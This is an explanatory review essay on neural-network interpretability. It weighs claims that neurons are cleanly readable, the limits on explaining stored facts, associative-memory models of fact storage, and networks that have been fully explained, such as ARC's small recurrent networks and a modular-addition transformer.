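Cammarata (2026) went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish the view that networks are tangled, but he now thinks he and others misread the original evidence. He presents the essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis.

Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and became the standard example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now says the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. In 2019, he and Chris Olah also found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They assumed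 the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

He then retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that engineers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He concludes that the original design had overloaded the later layers and that weak tools had made the result look worse.

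The more telling experiment varied the size of the network over a 300-fold range. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories rather than mixing more unrelated things. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for particular cars. If networks mix unrelated things because they run out of neurons, as the theory of superposition holds, the smallest networks should have been the most mixed.

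This counts against superposition as an explanation of InceptionV1. It is weaker evidence about language models, because InceptionV1 sorts pictures into a fixed set of categories, while a language model has to store millions of loosely related facts.

For language models, Cammarata relies on a pattern he calls *recursive generalization*. A neuron starts with one job during training and takes on others, each developing from an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would probably think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

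To say how common such neurons are, Cammarata has to count them, and in current models each neuron counts twice. Most recent designs use gated neurons:

$$a_i = \text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

The vectors $g_i$ and $u_i$ are learned patterns, and SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. The neuron adds $a_i w_i$ to the residual stream, where $w_i$ is its fixed output vector. Because $u_i \cdot x$ can be positive or negative, the neuron can add $w_i$ or subtract it, often in quite different contexts. Cammarata calls these two directions the neuron's poles.

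In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2–4%. He reports similar results in much larger models, including Kimi K3.

The figures from 2023 were much lower. Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their small model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got a 0, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In the same year, Cammarata started a project at OpenAI that interpreted neurons automatically. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description. A model then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. Only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, or about 1.7%, had descriptions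 that captured more than half of the variation in their activations.

Better tools and newer architectures probably account for some of the rise from 1.7% to 90%, but the two numbers also measure different things. The OpenAI score penalised a description for every activation it failed to predict. The audit measures whether a pole has one main job, which leaves room for judgement about what belongs to that job. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on how far down into weak activations one looks and on what counts as one thing. A Titanic neuron, for example, responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. An automated tool once assigned this neuron an unrelated job because it looked only at earlier words. The neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Cammarata says he kept an overall number mainly because early reviewers wanted one, and that it matters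 much less than why things share a neuron.

Recursive generalization makes it even harder to judge whether things are related, because almost any two things can be linked through enough intermediate steps. A sceptic must therefore be able to check a claimed relation, for example by testing whether a description of the neuron predicts what it will do on new text.

### What the descriptions can predict

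Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire ran that check in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers consists of many small blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. One additional shared expert processes every token.

They first tested how many neurons matter at once. On each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts (320 of 4,096 per layer) and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Strong activations are also the easiest to describe, so if they account for most of the model's performance, describing them would explain much of how it works.

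Whether 2.9% is small depends on what one compares it with. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, and 1.7 comes from unpredictability in the text that no model could remove. A 2.9% rise adds 0.058 to the remaining 0.3, which is almost a fifth. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) made the related complaint that splicing an SAE into a model usually made its predictions only as good as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought that many people outside interpretability research didn't realise this, perhaps partly because almost all papers on SAEs reported their scores on a linear scale.

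*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found a more specific problem, which is that Tigges and colleagues had left the shared expert untouched. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, or 12% if one ranks all the neurons together and allows the same rise in loss.

The group then took the 2.9% rise as a fixed budget and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within it. Four families of ordinary models, without experts, gave these results:

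| Family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In every family, the larger model needed a smaller share of its neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still went up, so there is more to explain each time one of them produces a token.

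Tigges and colleagues also studied each neuron's function by tracing which earlier components drive it and which later ones use its output. They grouped these patterns into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

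AI agents wrote the descriptions after running experiments on each neuron. Tigges and colleagues scored the descriptions in several ways, with quite different requirements.

The best-known figure is 95%, the accuracy with which a judge model used a description of a neuron to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. But the comparison passages were random text, which is seldom related to a neuron's subject. A judge told to look for Colorado would do well, and a judge told only to look for American places probably would too. The comparison would need to include near misses, such as passages about Utah, to show which description is more accurate.

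Accuracy on a balanced test is also a poor guide to performance on ordinary text, where most neurons rarely fire strongly. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge misses 5% of those passages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would find 95 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

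Simulation is a much harder test. A model has to predict the neuron's activation token by token from the description alone, and the researchers then replace the real activations with the predictions. The predictions undid 73% of the restorable damage caused by switching the neuron off, which is impressive for a short piece of text. If four-fifths of the damage could be restored, the descriptions would have recovered about 58% of the total damage. The test also covered only strong activations and replaced neurons one at a time. If thousands of neurons were replaced at once, small errors might build up from layer to layer, as they did with Ameisen and colleagues' transcoder.

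Finally, the agents used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is strong evidence that the descriptions identify what those neurons respond to most, but not that they cover everything the neurons respond to.

Another doubt applies to mixture-of-experts models in general. An expert receives only the tokens the router sends it, so its neurons may look selective because the router has already sorted the text. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, so the objection may not apply there.

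### The neuron that adds "John"

None of these tests was specifically about facts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) addressed the complaint that facts are spread over too many neurons to read. Both worked at Anthropic, Shone through its fellowship programme. They studied what a neuron adds when it fires, rather than what makes it fire, using the J-lens, which translates a direction in the residual stream into the words it makes the model more likely to say.

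Their main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. It fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". Anyone who looked only at the inputs would call the neuron polysemantic. An earlier automated description, based on when the neuron fires, doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so it is reasonable to compare a contribution from layer 12 with one from layer 28.

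For facts, Shone and Dunlap confirmed part of the complaint, because making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed and still readable. The mixed two-neuron layer that stored facts about Beats Music and France shows how the result could easily have been different. One of its neurons added "Paris" in response to a music company, and the other cancelled it. If real models stored most facts this way, the neurons behind a fact would often represent things unrelated to it.

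However, what a neuron adds is only half of the explanation. "It adds John" describes neuron 2760's output well, but doesn't explain how the neuron comes to fire for a password cracker. The stored fact is that link between the tool and the name, and it lies in the neuron's input patterns and in whatever earlier layers supplied to them. These readings are also probably least reliable in early layers, where the J-lens is noisy and models seem to do much of their subject lookup.

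In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) asks how a model can know more facts than it has neurons if the neurons are this clean. Linsefors argues that superposition belongs mainly in the residual stream, which needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama 3.1 8B, the stream is only 4,096 numbers wide, and all 459,000 neurons write to it. Linsefors expects that overlapping the neurons as well would create too much interference. One way for clean neurons to hold many facts is for facts to share neurons. A neuron that adds "John" can serve every fact whose answer is John, as long as something makes it fire at the right times.

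Readable neurons have some practical value. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, as SAE features did at Google DeepMind. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also studied models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the forgetting methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped to show how.

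### Ninety per cent and a hundredth of one per cent

Cammarata's essay drew attention far beyond the field. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had praised it and that a researcher there had called it a "major moment in scientific history". Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a financial interest in how people receive the essay. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about buying it or forming a partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire staff produced both the audit and the November tests, so the results from Transluce and Anthropic are stronger confirmation than another Goodfire study would be, though Goodfire's financial interest is no reason to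 think the measurements are wrong. No one outside Goodfire has yet checked the 90% figure, but inneratom-ai has announced a check.

Other researchers were much less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier, according to *Media Monitor*. The November studies have since supported the hunch with measurements. They do less to address his second criticism, because explaining why a model gave a particular answer still requires working out how thousands of neurons combine.

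Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. This objection has some merit, because the audit counts a neuron with one main job and several offshoots as clean. A reader who hears that 90% of neurons are readable may well imagine something closer to a labelled diagram.

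Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks, raised the bluntest objection. He wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

Hilton's and Cammarata's figures differ by a factor of about 9,000, but they could both be roughly right. Cammarata counts neurons that have a description. Hilton estimates how much of the model's working anyone understands, and most of that working lies in how the neurons act together. Researchers have no agreed unit for such an estimate, so Hilton's 0.01% is better read as a judgement of scale than as a measurement.

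The gap can arise because the model's output depends on which combination of neurons is active. Describing 100 neurons takes 100 descriptions, but if five are active at a time, there are about 75 million possible combinations. Most will never occur, and many of the rest will behave as the individual descriptions suggest, but researchers still have to find the exceptions. Cammarata himself says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

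The number of possible connections grows in the same way. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for each token, which makes roughly 40 billion pairs in which an earlier neuron might influence a later one. Descriptions of neurons also leave out attention heads, which seem to store some facts themselves. They also omit the weak activations that Tigges and colleagues set to zero, which changed the loss by 2.9%.

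Accurate descriptions of every neuron active on "Beats Music is owned by" would not fully explain why the model answers "Apple". One neuron might stand for music companies, another for American technology firms, and a third for Apple's products. These descriptions would show why "Apple" is a plausible answer, but several of the same neurons would also make "Sony" more likely, since Sony is a technology firm with a music business. The model answers "Apple" because of how hundreds or thousands of contributions, some of them negative, add up. Their exact sizes depend on what earlier layers computed about the name "Beats Music". Explaining the answer would mean tracing that sum back through the layers, and repeating the work for each fact.

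## Can an account of stored facts be shorter than the facts?

A good explanation usually saves work. Someone who understands addition doesn't need a list of sums, and someone who knows that most English plurals end in "s" only has to learn the exceptions. If similar rules covered facts, researchers could explain a model's knowledge without tracing every answer separately.

No rule produces a person's birthday. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented people such as Anya Forger, born on 2 October 1996. They picked each birthday at random from 67,200 dates, so nothing else about Forger hints at hers. Suppose someone wants to describe the birthdays of $N$ such people, each with $M$ possible dates. There are $M^N$ ways to assign the dates, but $B$ bits (zeros and ones) can form only $2^B$ different descriptions. Having a description for every possible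 assignment therefore requires

$$2^B \ge M^N, \qquad \text{so} \qquad B \ge N \log_2 M$$

With 67,200 possible dates, each birthday needs about 16 bits, so a million people's birthdays need about 2 megabytes. This limit applies to a printed list, a model's parameters, and any explanation from which a reader could work out all the birthdays. Some sets have shorter descriptions, for instance if everyone was born on 1 May. But for random birthdays, the chance that the whole set has a description even 20 bits shorter than the limit is less than one in a million.

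Real facts are rarely this random. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates that general knowledge can narrow an institution's founding year to about 500 candidates. Picking the right one still takes about 9 bits.

### A scheme and its contents

A telephone directory lists names in alphabetical order, each followed by that person's number. That sentence explains the directory's scheme, but a complete account would also have to include the numbers, which can't be worked out from the scheme. Similarly, a complete account of how a model stores facts would have to explain how its parameters turn questions into answers and also list the facts. The explanation might fit on a page however many facts there are, but the list can't be shorter than the counting argument allows.

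Replacing the list with a description of how the model was trained would not make the account shorter, because the description would have to include the training data. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, though researchers understand the trained result far less well. But the code produces that result only when run on the training data, which *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) calls "undeniably non-compact". In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a language model that takes up about 32 gigabytes and learned from about 7 terabytes of text. A description that included the text would be more than 200 times as long as the model.

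### Storing 10,000 facts in 1,000 dimensions

A linear associative memory, a design that dates from the 1970s, shows how short a scheme can be. It represents each question by a vector $k_i$, the key, and its answer by a vector $v_i$, the value. (It is simpler than the key-value account of MLP layers, because it has no neurons.) A single matrix stores all the pairs:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

Each term is a whole table, which contains the product of every number in $v_i$ with every number in $k_i$, and $W$ is the sum of these tables. To look up fact $j$, one multiplies $W$ by its key. If every vector has length 1, the result is

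$$W k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \ne j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i$$

The first term is the right answer, and the rest is interference from the other facts. The interference disappears if all the keys are at right angles to each other, but a space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 such keys.

Random keys make it possible to store more facts. In 1,000 dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 are nearly at right angles, with a dot product typically about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.032, in size. To read out an answer, one takes the dot product of $W k_j$ with each candidate value and picks the one with the highest score. The right answer gets about 1 from its own term. Each of the other facts raises or lowers a candidate's score by about 0.032 × 0.032 = 0.001. With 10,000 facts, these contributions mostly cancel and leave noise of about $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.001 = 0.1$.

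| Facts stored | Score of the right answer | Noise on each score | Typical highest wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 100,000 | about 1 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The memory can therefore recall 10,000 facts in 1,000 dimensions almost without error, but not 100,000. With 10,000 facts, the interference vector is about three times as long as the vector for the right answer, but recall still works because the interference is only weakly aligned with any single candidate.

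Every number in $W$ is a sum over all 10,000 facts, so no number belongs to a single fact, and inspecting them one by one would reveal nothing readable. Two equations still explain the scheme completely, but neither specifies which answer goes with which key.

### From one matrix to a transformer

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a memory like this can hold a number of facts roughly proportional to the number of entries in $W$, if every fact has a different answer. When facts share answers, their interference adds up. If the 10,000 facts had only three possible answers, such as three sports, about 3,333 facts would add interference to each sport's score. The noise would be about $\sqrt{3333} \times 0.032 = 1.8$, which is larger than the signal of 1.

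An MLP layer can reduce this interference. In Nichani and colleagues' construction, a wide enough layer in effect raises the product of two keys to a power. Cubing leaves an exact match at 1 but shrinks 0.032 to about 0.00003. They also proved that a one-layer transformer can pick out a subject and a relation from irrelevant words and always give the right answer if it has roughly as many attention parameters, or roughly as many MLP parameters, as there are facts. When they trained small transformers on this task, the number of facts stored rose in proportion to the total parameter count.

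Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, show that one can rewrite almost any MLP layer exactly as an associative memory. For $F$ example inputs $x_i$ with outputs $y_i$,

$$\text{MLP}(z) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} y_i\, K(x_i, z)$$

where $K$ measures how similar the new input $z$ is to each example, judged by the neurons' activations. This may look like a complete explanation of the layer, but it holds whatever the layer computes, as long as the examples are varied enough. It also contains a list of inputs and outputs, so it is no shorter than the facts. More usefully, Garcia and colleagues found that inside a transformer the right answer has to win by a clear margin, because attention supplies the layer with slightly noisy keys.

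In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) separated a scheme for storing facts from the facts themselves. They calculated an MLP layer's weights directly from a list of facts, without the usual training. In a one-layer transformer, they then swapped this layer for another that held different facts. The transformer gave the new answers accurately without further training, and its loss on unrelated tokens rose by only about 3%. Anyone who knows how they built the layers can understand the scheme without seeing the facts. Nobody designed the layers in large models, so researchers have to discover the scheme.

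### How many facts fit in a model?

The list for a real model would be long. The two best-known measurements of capacity both count stored bits by how much less uncertain a model is than someone guessing. Someone guessing a birthday gives the right date a probability of 1/67,200, so a model that is certain of the date has stored about 16 bits, and one that gives it a probability of 1/4 has stored about 14.

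Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 10 million invented people. Each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender together contained 47.6 bits of information. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. At 1,000 exposures, even models with no MLP layers stored about 2 bits per parameter, which is further evidence that attention layers can hold facts.

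Morris and colleagues trained models of up to 20 million parameters on strings of random tokens instead of language. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a set of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits and no patterns. As they added strings, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the parameters' precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

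The two figures probably differ mainly because the tasks do. Morris and colleagues' models only have to learn exact sequences, and the researchers count all the information in them. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, although their models also have to learn the sentences that express them. Allen-Zhu and Li also checked that the models could use the facts to answer questions. The 2-bit figure is therefore a better guide to usable knowledge, and the 3.6-bit figure is a better guide to raw storage.

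For a model with 8 billion parameters, the rates give these totals:

| Bits per parameter | Total bits | Facts of 50 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (facts met 100 times) | 8 billion | 160 million |
| 2 (facts met 1,000 times) | 16 billion | 320 million |
| 3.6 (random strings) | 28.8 billion | 576 million |

Fifty bits is a lot for one fact, since all six attributes of an invented person take about that many. On the other hand, the totals are extrapolated from much smaller models and assume ideal training data. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about 20 times less useful knowledge at 100 exposures. Marking the useful passages with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two.

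At 2 bits per parameter, the full list would take 2 gigabytes, while the parameters take 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. So the list could be about eight times shorter than the model, but a person reading one fact per second without stopping would still need ten years to finish it.

### Fifteen hundred athletes

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried to explain one such lookup in a real language model, Pythia-2.8b. From a larger set, they chose 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the right sport (baseball, basketball or American football) more than half of the probability. By ablating parts of the model, they reduced the task to three steps:

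1. The first two layers bring the parts of the name together at its last token. For names of two tokens, the result is close to the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname.
2. The next five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons, turn this into a vector from which a linear map can read the sport.
3. Attention heads, mainly one in layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

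This simplified version still got about 86% of the sports right. The team understood the first and last steps well but could not explain the middle one, the lookup itself.

The lookup can't be linear. If it were, the outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would have to add up to the same total as the outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, although only the first two names belong to famous basketball players. Two results count against the simplest alternative, a set of neurons that each fire only when both parts of a name are present and then add everything the model knows about that person. With such neurons, the five layers could work in parallel, but cutting the connections between them did significant harm, so later layers seem to build on earlier ones. And across nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not those that mattered for another.

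Google DeepMind then tested whether the earlier layers scramble each name into a unique code, which later layers look up. If so, a probe for the athlete's sport should do no better than guessing until the lookup begins. Instead, its accuracy improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The early layers might still scramble names while keeping some information about the sport, but this weaker hypothesis proved extremely hard to test. The team also found a neuron that responded more to baseball players than to other athletes. Setting its activation to the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to "goal" in "goalkeeping", and a single neuron leaves most of the lookup unexplained.

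Afterwards, Google DeepMind argued that there might have been little to find. People can make sense of an intermediate step if it represents something that many cases share, as a detector of vertical edges does in image recognition. If some shared property of athletes' names revealed their sport, the model could use it to guess the sports of athletes it had never come across, and the task would not be pure memorisation. If no such property exists, a neuron's activation is only a mixture of table entries, such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, and the only full explanation would be to write out the table.

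This argument rules out meaningful intermediate steps, but not a short description of the scheme. Two equations explain how an associative memory works, even though its interference doesn't represent anything. The team accepts that a scheme with a short description might exist. For example, each neuron might make a weak, independent guess at the sport, and the network might add up the guesses. But whenever they ruled out one scheme, several similar ones remained. Shone and Dunlap's later finding that the neurons behind a fact mostly represent related concepts also suggests that real lookups have more readable parts than a pure table would.

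### Facts that come in patterns

Most facts that people ask about are less arbitrary than a random birthday. Google DeepMind's researchers call learning such partly predictable facts "memorisation with rules of thumb". Suppose there are 90 teams, 30 in each of three sports. Listing an athlete's team takes 6.5 bits, and listing the sport separately takes another 1.6. But the team determines the sport, so for 1,500 athletes, a table of each team's sport takes about 140 bits and replaces about 2,400 bits of separate listings. The team is also a meaningful intermediate step that researchers could look for in the model.

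Training seems to favour such savings. On real text, Morris and colleagues' models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. They then memorised less of each passage and got better at predicting new text, perhaps because a full model has to share information between passages. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports a related tendency even without the usual pressures to generalise. Models stored items in positions that reflected the relationships between them, although separate lookups would have fitted the data equally well. If large models do this with facts, a description of the arrangement could cover many facts at once.

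*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) equates structure with compressibility and holds that what needs explaining about a network is how it generalises. On that view, a good explanation could omit arbitrary facts, but nobody could use it to predict what the model will say about a particular founding year.

These arbitrary facts don't seem to be getting easier to compress. Li tested language models on 1,400 questions, many about obscure institutions and researchers, after removing questions that a model could answer by applying a rule. Across 93 models with public weights, a model's size accounted for 91% of the variation in its score. Newer models did no measurably better than older ones of the same size, although other research has found that general capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. Li chose questions that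 resist compression, so the result doesn't show how much of a model's knowledge resists it.

### Letting software write the list

A long list can still be useful, because readers can look up only the entries they need, as they do in a telephone directory. Storage isn't an obstacle either, since 2 gigabytes of facts would fit on a phone. AI agents already write descriptions of neurons, and software could also question a model about millions of subjects and store the answers in a searchable catalogue.

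Such a catalogue would record the model's answers but not how its parameters produce them, so it would also need an account of the storage scheme. It would cover only the questions someone thought to include, and each fact would need several questions because models often recall a fact in one direction or format but not in another.

Knowing the scheme would make the catalogue more reliable. In the associative memory with 10,000 facts, the top score is about 1 for a stored key and about 0.4 for a key that was never stored, so software could tell a stored fact from a guess. This is harder to do with a language model's answers. Claude, for example, credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he didn't write.

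## Has any neural network been explained completely?

Yes, but the clearest case is a network with only 10 parameters. Researchers have explained larger networks only in part or to a looser standard. Nearly all of this work concerns tasks that follow a rule, such as finding the largest number in a list.

### From 10 parameters to 432

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Jacob Hilton works, published it as a challenge to anyone who hopes to explain language models fully. One family of these networks finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which read the list one number at a time and update a few neurons $h$ after each:

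$$h_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}(W_h h_t + W_x x_t), \qquad \text{scores} = W_o h_n$$

The simplest network ARC describes has two neurons and reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, so it only has to identify the smaller one. ARC worked out weights that do this perfectly. With those weights, the neurons compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_0)$ and $\max(0, x_0 - x_1)$. If the list is 3, 5, the results are 2 and 0, which give the first position the higher score. If it is 5, 3, the results are 0 and 2, and the second position gets the higher score.

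The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights but makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. ARC derived this rate from the weights. The difference between the two scores is $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where the positive constants $a_0$ and $a_1$ depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In the two regions that include inputs with $x_0 = x_1$, the constants match to within about 1 part in 2,048. The network therefore makes mistakes only when $x_0$ and $x_1$ are almost equal, which happens in about 1 in $2\pi \times 2{,}048$ lists.

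ARC judges whether this is a full explanation by counting surprises in bits. Checking that a weight is positive adds one bit, because a random weight would pass half the time. The whole explanation uses about 40 bits, of which 22 come from the two close matches between constants. Training probably had to narrow down the weights by about that much, so ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. The standard rules out explaining a deep network by checking every region, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the explanation would soon use more bits than the weights contain.

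The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and thinks it more or less fully understands this network.

ARC could not do the same for a 432-parameter network that identifies the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC understands five of its 16 neurons, which track quantities such as the largest number so far, or the largest so far when one particular number is left out. When the number left out is the largest overall, the largest remaining number is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC couldn't match them to the hand-built design. It also couldn't derive the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently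 as one can estimate it by testing the network on random lists.

Size alone doesn't explain the difficulty. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of networks with almost 328,000 weights without running them. For some levels of accuracy, this takes less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling needs. However, those weights were random. The method first assumes that activations follow a bell curve and then tracks small deviations from it, but training can produce larger, more specific deviations. One ARC researcher, writing in a personal capacity, says the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem that involves finding such learned structure.

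### Explanations that shorten a proof

ARC also funded a project that tests explanations by using them in proofs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head, no MLP layer and about 8,300 parameters. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

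The attention head gives about 3.4 times as much weight to each number as to the number one below it, so it attends mostly to the largest, then copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy. A good explanation should make the proof short and keep the bound close to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that this method rewards both simplicity and accuracy.

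One can always prove the exact accuracy by running the network on all 16.8 million possible lists. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of proving a bound, including these:

| Method | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Treat attending and copying separately, and check only lists with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
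| Use more of the explanation to avoid checking those lists one by one | 70.2% | 2 million |

The middle method is a clear success, because it cuts the work by a factor of about four million and loses less than five percentage points. The shortest proofs lose much more because a proof must allow for the worst case in anything unexplained. A hundred unexplained errors of 0.01 add up to 1 if they all have the same sign, but only to about 0.1 if their signs are random. Gross and colleagues found a severe case of this in the four matrices that together determine where the head attends. A simple approximation of the matrices' product is very accurate, but when the researchers approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, the guarantee became worthless.

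A weak guarantee can also come from a weak proof technique. With one common way of simplifying a matrix, the guaranteed accuracy was 0.0003%. A better way of bounding the resulting error raised it to 63%, although the researchers understood the network only about as well as before.

The main gap in the explanation was how the head copies the number. Gross and colleagues could see that the relevant matrices copy it, but they found no shorter way to prove this than multiplying the matrices out. They repeated the work on another 604 networks with lists of other lengths, but not on networks with MLP layers, where language models are thought to store many of their facts. Small errors can build up further with each extra layer, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't.

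### Addition on a circle

The best-known explanation of a whole network is of a one-layer transformer with about 226,000 parameters. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two numbers modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

The network does this with waves. For a few whole numbers $k$, called frequencies, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Then:

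1. The token vectors represent each input as positions on circles, $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ for the number $a$, and likewise for $b$.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply and combine these to get the position of the sum. For example, the rule $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$, with $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$, gives $\cos(w_k(a+b))$.
3. The output matrices compare this position with every possible answer $c$ and add up the results:

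$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

The constants $\alpha_k$ are positive. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so every wave peaks at the right answer. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One would not be enough, as some scores for 100 + 20 show if every $\alpha_k$ is 1:

| Answer | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
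|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 23 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

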